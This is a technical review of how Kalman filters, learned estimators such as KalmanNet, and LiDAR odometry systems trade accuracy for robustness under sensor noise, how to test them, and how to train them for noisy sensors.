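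For a fixed gain, the error is a linear function of the noise variance. In the second row, for example, 0.060 + 2.4 × 0.41 gives the 1.05 in the table, up to rounding. If the added noise variances sum to at most γ, the paper's recipe for a robust filter is to minimise P(K) + γS(K). By linearity, this quantity is the error the filter would have if every measurement had γ more noise variance. The robust filter is therefore an ordinary Kalman filter designed for a noisier sensor, and the gain of 0.2 is the Kalman gain for a noise variance of about 1.14. Al Makdah and colleagues derive the recipe for small changes in the noise, but by linearity it also holds for large ones.

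### The driving experiments

Al Makdah and colleagues simulated a vehicle following a set path to see how the trade-off affects control. They designed one controller around a Kalman filter for a noise variance of 0.1 and another around a robust filter. The Kalman filter controller followed the path more closely at that variance and remained the better choice for small deviations from the training noise, but the robust controller followed it more closely when they raised the variance to 2.5.

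The result at 2.5 is expected, since the robust filter's setting corresponds to a design variance of about 3.4, much closer to 2.5 than to 0.1. The more informative result is that the trade-off appeared in a system the theorem's proof does not fully cover, because a vehicle's position does not drift back to zero by itself. The trade-off also appeared when the researchers optimised the filter and the controller together.

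In a second test they used CARLA, a driving simulator, to measure the errors of a perception map in clear and in rainy weather. The theorem assumes Gaussian errors, but these need not be Gaussian. They designed six filters of different accuracy and compared the filters' errors under the two distributions. The filter that was most accurate in clear weather had the largest relative increase in error in rain, and the least accurate had the smallest.

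This supports the trade-off but is weaker evidence than it seems, because dividing by the clear-weather error makes a filter that is accurate in clear weather look sensitive to rain. If one filter's error rises from 1 to 3 in rain and another's rises from 4 to 8, the first has twice the relative increase but is still more accurate in rain. Whether a filter that is accurate in clear weather is the wrong choice depends on its absolute error in rain and how often it rains.

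The theorem describes random noise whose variance has changed. *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (Zhang, Lee et al., 2021) derives a related result for an attacker who picks the worst disturbance. It computes that disturbance exactly for a Kalman filtering problem, bounds the resulting error, and relates the error to the system's observability, meaning how strongly the measurements respond to each part of the state. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds on how much accuracy a filter designed against such attacks loses when there is no attack.

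### How a filter can escape the trade-off

The theorem assumes a single gain for all conditions. A filter that re-estimates the noise from its innovations as it runs can instead adjust its gain. In the one-number example, the filter with gain 0.597 has an innovation variance of 0.25 under the noise it was designed for. When the noise variance rises to 2.5, the innovation variance rises to 3.4, about 14 times its design value. An adaptive filter can then lower its gain towards 0.122 and raise it again when the noise subsides. It would approach an error of 0.060 in good conditions and 0.304 in bad ones, and no fixed gain can achieve both.

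But large innovations can also mean that the machine is moving more erratically. If the variance of w rose from 0.1 to 2.9 while the sensor stayed as good as before, the innovations would grow by the same factor, but the best gain would be 0.97. A filter adjusted for the wrong cause would change its gain in the wrong direction. The signs of successive innovations help distinguish the two cases. They tend to be opposite with a noisier sensor (a correlation of −0.29 in this example) and the same with more erratic motion (+0.34). Estimating this correlation reliably takes a few dozen readings, and the filter runs with the wrong gain until then.

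Classical adaptive filters make this correction by estimating the covariances and putting them into the Kalman formulas. The survey *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (2024) lists this adaptability among the strengths of Kalman-type methods. A filter trained end to end for accuracy may have no separate covariance to replace, because the effect of the noise is spread over the network's weights.

### Learned Kalman filters under changed noise

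KalmanNet, the design behind many recent learned filters, keeps the prediction and correction steps of a Kalman filter but computes the gain with a recurrent neural network, a network with memory. Engineers train it on sequences of readings with known true states, without having to specify the noise. Its gain can vary because its inputs include recent innovations, so the theorem on fixed gains does not strictly apply. However, training at a single noise level gives the network no examples of how the gain should change when the noise grows.

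Zhang, Ni and colleagues tested this with the recorded path of a real robot (*Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, 2026). They added artificial noise to the robot's positions and raised the noise variance 500-fold, from 0.01 to 5, halfway through each test window. None of the filters received notice of the change.

| Filter | Mean squared error (position and velocity) |
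|---|---|
| Kalman filter with the old noise setting | 0.38 |
| KalmanNet with frozen weights | 8.2 |
| KalmanNet, weights updated at every step | 0.77 |
| KalmanNet, updates scaled by a change detector | 0.09 |

KalmanNet's error was 21 times that of a Kalman filter with an equally outdated noise setting. One possible reason is that large innovations in its training data came mostly from poor predictions, for which a high gain is appropriate. The two lower rows show label-free adaptation, which adjusts the weights so that the filter predicts the next measurement better. With continuous updating, the error was still twice that of the Kalman filter, which Zhang, Ni and colleagues attribute to needless weight changes. The version with a change detector did best and about halved the number of updates.

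The table omits the natural comparison, a classical filter that re-estimates the noise. In the same paper's simulations of a linear system whose sensor noise suddenly increased, the best learned filter's error was 3 to 29 times that of a Kalman filter given the new covariance. So when engineers know the equations of motion and can measure the new noise, updating the covariance is the better remedy.

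Other experiments found much milder effects. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Adaptive Kalman Filtering via Optimal Transport*, trained KalmanNet at one noise level on the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic test problem, and tested it at five levels between 0.001 and 10 times the training variance. At the training level, its mean squared error was 2.4 times that of a filter given the true covariances, and at the two extremes it was 3.7 times. Most of the gap was therefore present without any noise mismatch.

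This test was less severe than its range of noise levels suggests. For a sensor that measures the state directly, a Kalman filter's error variance equals its gain times the noise variance (in the second row of the earlier table, 0.597 × 0.1 gives 0.060). In the Lorenz experiment, the error of the filter with the true covariances stayed proportional to the noise variance to within about 10%. The best gain must therefore have been nearly the same at all five levels, so a network that had learned it could use it at every level.

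A method proposed by He and colleagues adjusts KalmanNet's weights during use until its predicted measurements are distributed like the observed ones. In this experiment, it reduced the error to between 1.3 and 2.6 times that of the filter with the true covariances, but the computation took about 40 times as long as an ordinary extended Kalman filter. A classical adaptive filter's errors were 2 to 7 times as large as those with the true covariances. On real satellite-positioning data from a robot, the method's improvement over unadapted KalmanNet was much smaller than the variation between test runs, except when training data were scarce.

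Some evidence favours learned filters. For tracking objects in video, *Motion Estimation for Multi-Object Tracking using KalmanNet with Semantic-Independent Encoding* (2025) trains filters with a noise parameter of 0.05 or 0.4 and tests them on data with values in between. Under every mismatch, all the learned filters beat a Kalman filter with the same wrong parameter. The parameter was off by a factor of eight at most, so this does not contradict the result for a 500-fold jump in variance. A learned filter can outperform a mismatched Kalman filter after a moderate change in noise and still do far worse than one after a drastic change.

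Larger errors on unfamiliar data do not always come from a change in noise. In *Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation* (2026), the two filters with the lowest errors on the training system, 0.428 and 0.434, had errors of about 2.84 on a second system with different equations of motion. Because the equations changed, the increase is weak evidence about the effect of noise mismatch.

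### What learned filters need in order to adapt

Several successors of KalmanNet aim to cope with changing conditions, but they require different information. *Adaptive KalmanNet* (2023) adjusts one network to different noise statistics through a single parameter. According to *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026), KalmanNet is first trained on similar noise levels and frozen, then a second network that modifies it is trained on the full range. At run time, someone has to supply the ratio of the noise variances, which is unknown if the noise changes without warning. Another variant, MAML-KalmanNet, can be retrained quickly but needs new readings with true states.

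*EM-KalmanNet* (Cohen, Shlezinger and Routtenberg, 2026) avoids both requirements by alternating between estimating the states and estimating an unknown part of the model, either how the state moves or how the sensor responds to it. The noise statistics stay implicit in the trained networks. The filter works on short blocks of readings and uses later readings in a block to improve earlier estimates, so a controller that needs an estimate immediately cannot use it unchanged.

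A network can also learn to infer the noise level from the readings themselves if its training data contain many noise levels. Akram and Vikalo trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on simulated linear systems with new noise covariances for every example. Given up to 40 past measurements, it predicted the next one almost as well as a Kalman filter with full knowledge of the system. Its accuracy hardly changed when it was not given the noise covariances. When it was not given the equations of motion either, the transformer came close to the Kalman filter for systems with two state variables but fell well short for systems with eight. The test noise came from the same range as the training noise, so these results do not show how accurate the transformer is outside that range.

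Falcon, Mortada and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive KalmanNet*, tested a change in noise that was absent from training. Their filter estimates the position and velocity of an object moving along a line, together with the covariance of its own error. They trained each of two versions on sequences with constant noise, half at a low level and half at a high one. In the test, the standard deviation of the noise jumped from 0.35 to 1.75 midway. Both versions lowered their gains after the jump, eventually to nearly the best values.

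But the transition took time. Before the jump, both versions were as accurate as a Kalman filter given the true noise levels. Five steps after the jump, their mean squared errors were about 3.5 times that filter's and slightly larger than those of a Kalman filter with a fixed, rough noise setting. A third version, trained on sequences with the same jump, had only about 1.4 times the error of the filter given the true noise levels.

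The stated error covariances were less reliable than the estimates. If they were correct, the squared error divided by the stated variance would average 2 for this two-number state. Five steps after the jump, it averaged 3.3 and 2.8 for the two versions, so both versions' stated covariances were too small. Before the jump, they had been too large for one version and too small for the other. Falcon and colleagues conclude that these versions only reproduce covariances similar to those seen in training. A controller that set its safety margin from the stated covariances would have had too small a margin when the estimates were least accurate.

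## How to test an estimator under noise

Falcon and colleagues discovered how slowly their filter adapts because their test included a sudden jump in noise. Other weaknesses are just as easy to miss, so testing starts with listing the disturbances the machine is likely to meet, with a range for each. For a delivery robot with a LiDAR, the list might include range noise of 1 to 4 cm, loss of up to 40% of the rays, a calibration offset of up to 2 cm, and dirt that blocks up to 40° of the view.

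The real sensor is the best source for the noise range. While a robot stands still, the true distances are constant, so any variation in the readings is noise. Gómez-Espinosa, Torres-Moreno and Blanco-Claraco (2026) analysed five LiDAR units this way in *MVSim-LIO*. One had noise of 6 mm at distances of 1 to 2 m and 21 mm at 16 to 32 m. This method cannot detect a constant offset, so engineers also need an independent measurement of the distance.

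### Comparing readings of the same state

A test should pair each disturbed reading with a clean reading of the same state. A drive in rain and a drive in sunshine also differ in traffic, speed and often route, so a difference in error may not come from the rain. Engineers can make pairs by adding disturbances to recorded readings, but the recordings already contain some noise, so these pairs measure only the effect of the added noise.

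Simulation avoids this problem. The MVSim-LIO benchmark has 30 routes through 15 virtual worlds and simulates each route at three noise levels. The first has no noise, the second has 2 cm of Gaussian range noise and a noisy motion sensor, and the third replaces the Gaussian range noise with a realistic LiDAR model that includes wide beams, missing returns and calibration errors. Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues tested eight configurations of odometry software, which tracks motion by matching successive scans. None of the eight is a learned estimator, but the lessons about testing also apply to learned estimators.

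From the first level to the second, the errors of the two most accurate configurations roughly doubled, while those of five others changed by less than 10%. The ratio is misleading for the same reason as in the rain test of Al Makdah and colleagues. The two configurations started from median clean errors of 1.5 to 4.6 cm, compared with 11 to 13 cm for three of the others, and one of the two still had the lowest median error under the realistic model. A test report should therefore give absolute errors as well as ratios.

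### Raising the severity

The next step is to raise each disturbance from zero to beyond its expected range and plot the error against severity. Suppose nine parallel rays measure the distance to a wall 1 m away, and the sensor reports 10 m for any ray it loses. One estimator returns the mean of the nine readings and another returns the median, and both are exact on clean readings.

| Disturbance | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
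|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Independent noise of 0.05 m on each ray | 0.017 m | 0.020 m |
| One lost ray | 1 m | 0 |
| Four lost rays | 4 m | 0 |
| Five lost rays | 5 m | 9 m |

A test with Gaussian noise alone would slightly favour the mean, even though a single lost ray ruins the mean's estimate. A test that stopped at four lost rays would miss the median's sudden failure at five.

Real systems are also vulnerable to specific kinds of noise. Yang, Pham and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of LiDAR Odometry and Localization*, applied 18 kinds of corruption to LiDAR scans and reported results at three severities. Random background points raised the error of one odometry system, KISS-ICP, from less than 0.6% to more than 80%. Another system, MULLS, was robust to most noise, but its error rose from 0.3% to over 18% when small clusters of points became sparser.

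Failure can also be as abrupt as in the table. In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) tested systems for simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), which build a map while locating the camera in it. They specify severity in physical units, such as metres of visibility, so that users can compare a result with a weather report. On a short driving recording they altered to look like a foggy night, the error of the hand-designed system ORB-SLAM3 rose from 0.21 m at 50 m visibility to about 30 m at 20 m visibility.

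To locate the failure more precisely, they used bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint between a severity that passes and one that fails. Eight trials narrowed the failure to between a visibility of 24 m, where the error was 0.30 m, and 21 m, where it was 28 m. In their fog model, at visibility V, an object at distance d keeps a fraction exp(−3.912 d/V) of its contrast. For an object 10 m away, this fraction falls only from 20% to 16% between the two visibilities, while the error grows 93-fold.

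Bisection relies on the error growing with severity, which it does not always do. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) applied 23 kinds of disturbance to one driving recording, each at five severities. Under simulated rain, the error of the learned system DROID-SLAM fell from 112 m at the lowest severity to 88 m at the highest. It is therefore worth testing a few severities on both sides of an apparent failure point. Each test is also worth repeating, because errors can differ between runs on identical data, as they did substantially when Yang, Pham and Yang ran the learned system NeRF-LOAM three times.

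A severity curve applies only to one combination of estimator, sensor and surroundings. In *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation*, Felix, Yu and colleagues (2025) degraded real scans in four steps, with about 15% to 40% of points missing, 1 to 5 cm of range noise and the field of view cut by 10° to 40°. In one office, the error of the odometry program FAST-LIO2 rose from 0.10 to 4.2 m with one LiDAR model, but only from 0.04 to 0.06 m with another. Felix and colleagues report one error per step, so readers cannot tell which kind of degradation increased the error.

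### Choosing the error measure

Suppose two estimators have equal clean error, and a car with ten readings per second drives a 50-second lap under realistic noise. Estimator A is wrong by 2 cm, equally often in either direction, except during the two seconds when the car passes a glass door. During those two seconds, it places the car 40 cm too far to the left. Estimator B is wrong by 5 cm everywhere, equally often in either direction.

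| Measure | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | How large is the error on average? | 3.5 cm | 5 cm |
| Bias (mean signed error) | How much error remains after averaging many estimates? | 1.6 cm | 0 |
| 95th percentile | What error do 95% of estimates stay within? | 2 cm | 5 cm |
| Mean error in the worst region | How large is the error where the estimator does worst? | 40 cm | 5 cm |
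| Longest run of errors above 30 cm | How long must the controller cope with a bad estimate? | 2 s | none |

A's error at the door is larger and lasts longer than the 30 cm, 0.3-second error that caused a collision in the earlier braking example. A reader who saw only the mean and the 95th percentile would still choose A.

Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues tuned FAST-LIO2 on five of the worlds in the MVSim-LIO benchmark. In the other ten, its error fell by a median of 44%, but the number of failed runs rose from 3 to 14 out of 180, nearly all of them in an open field. The 44% covers only runs that both the tuned and untuned versions completed, so it does not reflect the additional failures.

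A test should separately count the runs that give no usable result. In the tests of Thomas and colleagues, the hand-designed system ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in only 62 of 101 attempts. The learned systems DPVO and DROID-SLAM always returned one, but often with an error above 100 m. Thomas and colleagues point out that a missing estimate can trigger a fallback, whereas a wrong one may reach the controller without warning. The disturbances probably caused only part of these errors, since the two learned systems already had median errors of 65 and 82 m on 11 undisturbed recordings.

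Engineers can find where an estimator is least accurate by dividing the states into regions by position, heading or speed and computing the error in each. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) take the largest error from each run in each region, so that a brief large error is not averaged out by many small ones. In their simulation of a car on a hill, blurred images caused much larger errors at some positions than at others. Smaller regions locate a problem more precisely but contain data from fewer runs.

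The surroundings often explain a bad region. In a straight road tunnel where most programs in the MVSim-LIO benchmark failed, 0.6% of the LiDAR points, which lay on lamps, signs and the sides of emergency niches, supplied 95% of the information about position along the tunnel. Disturbing just those points hardly changes the scan but can ruin the estimate.

### Testing with the controller in the loop

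All of these tests can use recorded drives, where the estimate does not affect the motion. In real use, errors change where the machine goes. Suppose a controller steers a car towards the middle of a corridor, and the estimator understates the car's distance from the middle by 0.1 m plus half the true distance. On a recorded drive along the middle, the error is 0.1 m. When the controller uses the estimate, the car settles where the estimated distance is zero, which is 0.2 m from the middle, and the error there is also 0.2 m. If the error grew by a metre or more for each metre from the middle, the car would drift into the wall.

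A closed-loop test should therefore count unsafe runs as well as measure errors. Sun and colleagues report the share of ten-second runs in which the machine leaves the safe region. They choose starting states from which it would leave within one second if the controller did nothing, because any controller would look safe if the machine started far from the boundary. When the controllers treated the perceived state as exact, 58% to 85% of runs were unsafe in the three simulated tasks. Repeating the runs from the same starting states with a clean sensor would show how many of the failures come from the controller itself.

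### How many runs a claim needs

If each run fails with probability p, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is just under 5%, so 300 runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, n runs without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence. If one run fails, supporting the 1% limit takes 473 runs. If 93 of 100 runs are safe, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of safe runs is about 86% to 97%.

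How to interpret a failure rate also depends on the length of each run. Even a 1% failure rate means an average of 3.6 failures per hour of driving if each run lasts ten seconds.

Comparing estimators also takes more runs than one might expect. Suppose one estimator fails in 7 of 100 runs and another in 3, with both tested on the same starting states and noise. If the first estimator also fails in those three runs, only four runs distinguish the two. Even if the estimators were equally good, the probability that all four runs would favour the same one is 1/8. With six such runs, the probability would be 1/32.

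These calculations require independent runs. Successive readings within a run share surroundings and often a disturbance, so 300 runs of 100 readings are not 30,000 independent tests. Geng and colleagues therefore treat each run as one unit. Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues compute confidence intervals by resampling whole worlds, because routes through the same world have the same geometry. If every run in 15 randomly chosen worlds succeeded, up to about 18% of all such worlds could still cause failures, no matter how many runs were done in each.

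Test results apply only to the conditions tested, however many runs there are. Yun and Azizan's 1,000 runs without a collision support a collision rate below 0.3% only for small round obstacles, and the same car hit larger, angular ones.

### How well simulated disturbances predict real ones

A simulated test is useful if it leads to the same decision as a test in real bad weather. There is good evidence from a neighbouring field that simulated tests can do this. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examines networks that assign each pixel of a street image to a category such as road or car. Their average performance under synthetic corruptions correlated strongly with their performance on photographs taken in adverse conditions, although some individual corruptions were poor predictors.

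The evidence that simulated conditions predict real performance is weaker for state estimators. Thomas and colleagues compared DPVO and DROID-SLAM on real drives in rain, in winter and in the evening. DROID-SLAM did better in simulated rain and fog, and also on the real rain and winter drives. It did better under simulated changes in brightness and contrast too, but on the real evening drive DPVO's error was 11 m lower. The simulated results therefore matched the real ones on two of three drives, and random guessing would do at least that well half the time. The results also depended on the simulation method. DPVO did better in 30 of 43 comparisons that used effects treating the image as flat, while DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 that used the scene's depth or a physical model.

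Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues ran four of their LiDAR configurations on 24 real recordings. The simulation and the recordings agreed on which configuration was better in five of the six possible pairs. This is also modest evidence, since two random rankings of four configurations agree on at least five pairs one time in six. Neither comparison shows that simulation predicts the size of the real error. Engineers can use simulated disturbances to find weaknesses and rule out candidates, but they still need recordings from the real sensor in bad conditions to know what error to expect.

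### Signs of a faulty test

Adding noise after preprocessing is a common mistake. If software shrinks each image by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, it reduces the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to a quarter. A test that adds the same noise after this step therefore makes it four times too strong. The learned odometry system DeLORA turns each LiDAR scan into an image and keeps only the nearest point for each pixel. Yang, Pham and Yang credit this step for DeLORA's stability under several disturbances, and a test that added noise to the finished image would miss that protection. The mistake can also make a test too easy. For example, adding Gaussian noise to the depths computed by a stereo camera leaves out the bias that pixel noise causes at long range.

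An error that does not change at all under noise is another reason to check the test. Yang, Pham and Yang found that none of their 18 corruptions reduced the accuracy of LocNDF, a learned system that locates a car on an existing map. The map may well explain this, but the result would be the same if the corrupted scans had never reached the estimator.

Using the same noise generator for training and testing makes an estimator look more robust than it is. Yang, Pham and Yang retrained DeLORA on ten of their corruptions, then tested it on other routes with corruptions from the same software. Its errors fell close to their level on clean data, but DeLORA may have learned the patterns that the software produces. A stricter test would use a different simulator, real bad weather or types of disturbance absent from training.

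Many tests draw new noise for every reading, but real errors can persist from one reading to the next. When a laser beam hits the edge of an object, for example, a LiDAR may report a point somewhere between the object and the background. If these errors hit edge pixels at random in each scan, only 2 to 4% of those pixels would never show one. In recordings from two stationary sensors, Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues found that 52% and 56% never did, so the errors kept recurring at the remaining pixels. An estimator cannot average out such errors, so a test that draws new noise for every scan makes it look more accurate than it will be in use.

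## How to train and structure an estimator for noisy sensors

If an estimator loses too much accuracy under noise in testing, engineers can change the training readings, limit how steeply the perception map responds to its input, or let the estimator combine readings over time. The right choice depends on what they know about the noise, and each remedy can do harm when that knowledge is wrong.

### Adding noise to the training readings

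The simplest remedy is to add fresh random noise to a reading each time training uses it, while keeping the true state as the target. For small noise, this works like penalizing the estimator's slope.

Take a map q̂ with one input and one output, and add noise ε with mean zero and variance σ² to the reading y. For small ε, the output is roughly q̂(y) + q̂′(y)ε, so the squared error is

(q̂(y) − x)² + 2(q̂(y) − x)q̂′(y)ε + q̂′(y)²ε².

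Over many draws of the noise, the middle term averages to zero and ε² averages to σ². What remains is

(q̂(y) − x)² + σ²q̂′(y)²,

the clean squared error plus a penalty on the squared slope. A more exact expansion adds the term σ²(q̂(y) − x)q̂″(y), which is small once the map fits the data well. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that training can do without this term, so engineers can also add the slope penalty directly and leave out the noise.

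In the corridor example, the estimate r1 + k(r1 + r2 − 1.5) is exact on clean readings for every k. Independent zero-mean noise of variance σ² on both ranges adds a mean squared error of σ²((1 + k)² + k²). This error is smallest at k = −0.5 for any nonzero σ, so even very weak noise in the training data is enough to determine the best k.

The drawback of stronger noise in training is that it pulls every estimate towards the middle of the corridor if training can also change the scale of the estimate. The table shows the result for a car that is equally likely to be anywhere across the corridor and whose range readings have 0.05 m of noise in use.

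| Noise added in training | Largest clean error | Typical error in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m | 0.0002 m | 0.035 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.005 m | 0.035 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.07 m | 0.053 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.30 m | 0.17 m |

Training with too little noise does no harm here because the sensor is accurate. With a stereo camera at long range, it would also do harm, because the penalty would be too weak to flatten a map that has to be steep to fit the clean data.

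### When the added noise is of the wrong kind

The penalty acts only along the directions in which the added noise changes the readings. Suppose the noise lengthens the left range by d and shortens the right range by d. The sum r1 + r2 stays at 1.5 m, so the estimate becomes r1 + d for every k, and training on this noise cannot determine k. The altered reading is also exactly the clean reading of a car that is d further from the left wall, so keeping the old target penalizes the estimator for responding to real movement.

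Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, recommend noise that moves a data point along the surface on which the clean data lie. They prove that this noise penalises only the slope along the surface. (Their penalty has the factor σ²/2, which fits a loss of half the squared error.) They aim to improve prediction for new inputs on the surface, so they regard noise that leaves it as mostly uninformative. For a noisy sensor, noise that leaves the surface is informative, because nearly all the independent noise in a LiDAR scan points off the surface.

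Methods borrowed from image classification can contain the same mistake. Rotating a picture of a cat doesn't change its label, but rotating a camera image may change the heading it shows.

The noise added in training also has to have the same shape as the sensor's noise. In the earlier example with nine parallel rays, training on Gaussian noise would favour the mean over the median, and a single lost ray would then cause an error of 1 m. To prepare the estimator for lost rays, the training procedure has to replace randomly chosen readings with the sensor's maximum range. If the sensor has an offset that lasts for a whole drive, the offset added in training has to stay constant throughout each sequence.

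This flexibility is the main advantage of noise over an explicit slope penalty, which has no natural way to represent a lost ray. But the penalty can be easier to tune. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) compares the two in a reservoir computer, a recurrent network in which training changes only the output weights. Changing the noise level required recomputing the network's response to the training data, while changing the penalty strength only required rescaling a matrix. In a deep network, either change requires new training, so the penalty largely loses this advantage.

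### Limiting the slope everywhere

Training with noise limits the estimator's average slope near the training readings, but the estimator can still be steep between those readings or beyond them. A bound on the Lipschitz constant applies everywhere, so a disturbance can change the estimate by at most the bound times the size of the disturbance.

Multiplying the largest stretching factors of a network's layers gives an upper bound on its slope, but the bound is usually far above the true value. Tang (2023), in *Synthesis of Data-Driven Nonlinear State Observers using Lipschitz-Bounded Neural Networks*, instead uses layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, whatever their weights. Scaling factors before and after these layers set the bound for the whole network, and ordinary training works without further constraints.

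Tang applies the limit to a Kazantzis–Kravaris/Luenberger observer, or KKL observer. It consists of a fixed linear filter, which turns past readings into a list of numbers z, and a learned map T† from z back to the state:

dz/dt = Az + By

x̂ = T†(z)

Engineers choose A and B before training. If A is diagonal with negative entries, each component of z is a running total of past readings in which older readings count exponentially less.

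Suppose a car drives along a line at constant speed v, and a sensor measures its position p. A running average that forgets at a rate λ lags behind the car by v/λ. With rates of 1 and 2 per second, the averages are m1 = p − v and m2 = p − v/2, in metres and seconds. Together they give the speed, 2(m2 − m1), and the position, 2m2 − m1. For more complicated motion there is usually no such formula, so a network learns to map the averages z to the state x from example pairs. This is possible if any two different states would have produced different readings at some time in the past.

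Tang tested the estimator on the chaotic Lorenz system, where the sensor measured one of the three state variables. Four filters with rates of 1, 2, 4 and 8 processed the readings. Tang drew 2,000 random moments from one long simulation and used 80% for training and 20% for validation.

In one experiment, Tang trained networks with different slope limits on noisy readings. Networks with a tight limit underfit, with large errors on both training and validation data, because they could not change their output quickly enough to separate states whose filter outputs lie close together. Relaxing the limit reduced both errors up to a point, after which they rose again, more strongly when the noise was larger. Suitable limits were about 100, 30 and 10 at noise levels of 1, 5 and 10, respectively.

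Tang attributes the later rise to overfitting, in which a network fits the noise in its training data, but overfitting does not explain why the training error also rose. A network with a looser limit can represent every function that a network with a tighter limit can, so its best possible training error cannot be larger. The fixed training schedule of 300 passes through the data may partly explain the rise in training error.

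In another experiment, Tang trained the networks on clean data, as an engineer with a perfect simulator might, and ran them on noisy readings. At low noise, loosening the limit reduced the error over a wide range. At noise levels of 3 and above, the error depended strongly on the limit. An engineer who used clean validation data to choose the limit would therefore set it too loose for a noisy sensor. The validation readings need to contain the expected noise even if the training readings do not.

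Tang also proves an error bound in which the slope magnifies the effects of noise and of having few samples. The bound applies to a network trained on noisy data and then given clean readings, so it does not bound the error when readings are noisy in use. Tang calls it conservative and recommends reading it qualitatively.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

A KKL observer averages readings as well as limiting its response to them. How much this helps depends on how the errors in successive readings are related. If n readings of a parked car have independent noise of standard deviation σ and a common offset b, the mean squared error of their average is

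b² + σ²/n.

With 0.05 m of noise and an offset of 0.02 m, the typical error falls from 0.054 m for one reading to 0.021 m for the average of 100 readings. Averaging 10,000 readings lowers it only to 0.020 m, because averaging does not reduce the offset.

Noise that persists for a few readings lies between these cases. If each error has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, the average of many readings has about nine times the variance it would have if the errors were independent. Averaging a hundred such readings therefore reduces the variance only about as much as averaging eleven independent ones.

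To remove an offset, an estimator needs a reading that the offset affects differently, such as the range to the opposite wall of the corridor.

Déda, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-based neural networks for flow estimation and control*, describe an observer in which one neural network models the flow to predict its next state and another corrects the prediction from the sensor readings. They tested it with white noise, which is independent between readings, and with time-correlated noise. In one simulation, 15 sensors measured a chaotic wave at some of its 60 grid points, and a controller used the estimates to damp the wave.

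| Sensors and noise | Oscillation left under control |
|---|---|
| 15 sensors, white noise of 0.03 | 9.5% |
| 15 sensors, white noise of 0.07 | 12.5% |
| 3 sensors, white noise of 0.03 | 13.9% |
| 15 sensors, correlated noise of 0.03 | 15.9% |

Déda and colleagues report signal-to-noise ratios that imply the correlated noise was about as strong as the weaker white noise. Correlation therefore did more damage than making white noise over twice as strong, although each row comes from a single simulation. Longer training sequences might help, as Déda and colleagues suggest, because the network would be trained on errors that develop slowly. In every case the test noise matched the training noise in kind and strength, so the experiment does not show how the observer performs under unexpected noise.

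The same work compares estimators with and without memory on measurements of a turbulent air flow. A network without memory reconstructed the flow from each noisy low-resolution image separately. Spurious structures appeared and vanished from frame to frame, even though the network had been trained on data with the same noise. The observer, which has memory, gave steadier and more accurate estimates. Its errors were comparable to those of a simple model that carried the measured inflow downstream, but that model had received clean inflow data and became much less accurate when the data were noisy.

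### Why a fast observer passes more noise

An observer with a long memory averages out more noise but takes longer to correct a wrong starting estimate or notice a change in the motion. For example, suppose the sensor on the car with two running averages delivers 100 readings per second, each with independent noise of 0.05 m. With filter rates of 10 and 20 per second, the position estimate is still 2m2 − m1, but the speed estimate becomes 20(m2 − m1). The factor of 20 is needed because the averages now lag so little that the difference between them is small.

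| | Rates 1 and 2 per second | Rates 10 and 20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a starting error in position to fall to 5% | 3 s | 0.3 s |
| Typical position error from noise | 0.007 m | 0.021 m |
| Typical speed error from noise | 0.004 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Speed error during long braking at 0.5 m/s² | 0.75 m/s | 0.075 m/s |

The slow filters are better while the car holds a steady speed and much worse when it brakes. The filter rates also affect the choice of slope limit. The exact formula for speed has a slope of 2.8 with the slow filters and 28 with the fast ones, so a limit of 10 would cause underfitting only with the fast ones.

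*Learning Robust State Observers using Neural ODEs* (Miao and Gatsis, 2022) describes this trade-off for KKL observers in general. When all filter rates increase by a factor k, the starting error decays k times as fast, but the paper's bound on the error from sensor noise grows as k to the power n − 1, where n is the number of filters. With three filters, doubling the rates quadruples that bound.

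The error bound in *KKL Observer Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Physics-Informed Learning* (2025) adds the network's fitting error to a noise term proportional to the square of (slope × noise ÷ filter rate). A faster filter would reduce the noise term if the slope stayed the same, but it also needs a steeper map. In the car example, when the filters produce running totals as in the equation for z, the slope needed to estimate the car's speed grows with the square of the filter rate, so the noise term increases with a faster filter.

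Miao and Gatsis tested the trade-off on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard system with two state variables, using a sensor that measured one of them. They compared observers with fixed rates against observers that learned their rates together with the map.

| Filter rates | Error without noise | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 5, 6 and 7 | 0.055 | 0.116 | 0.321 |
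| Fixed at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.227 | 0.256 |
| Learned with Gaussian noise in training | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0.111 |
| Learned with a penalty on fast rates | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.146 |

Gaussian noise doubled the fast observer's error but raised the slow observer's by only 9%. Much of the slow observer's error probably comes from the first ten seconds or so, before it converged. The observer trained with noise used rates between 0.63 and 0.83 and lost almost no accuracy on clean readings. It also did best under uniform noise, which was absent from its training.

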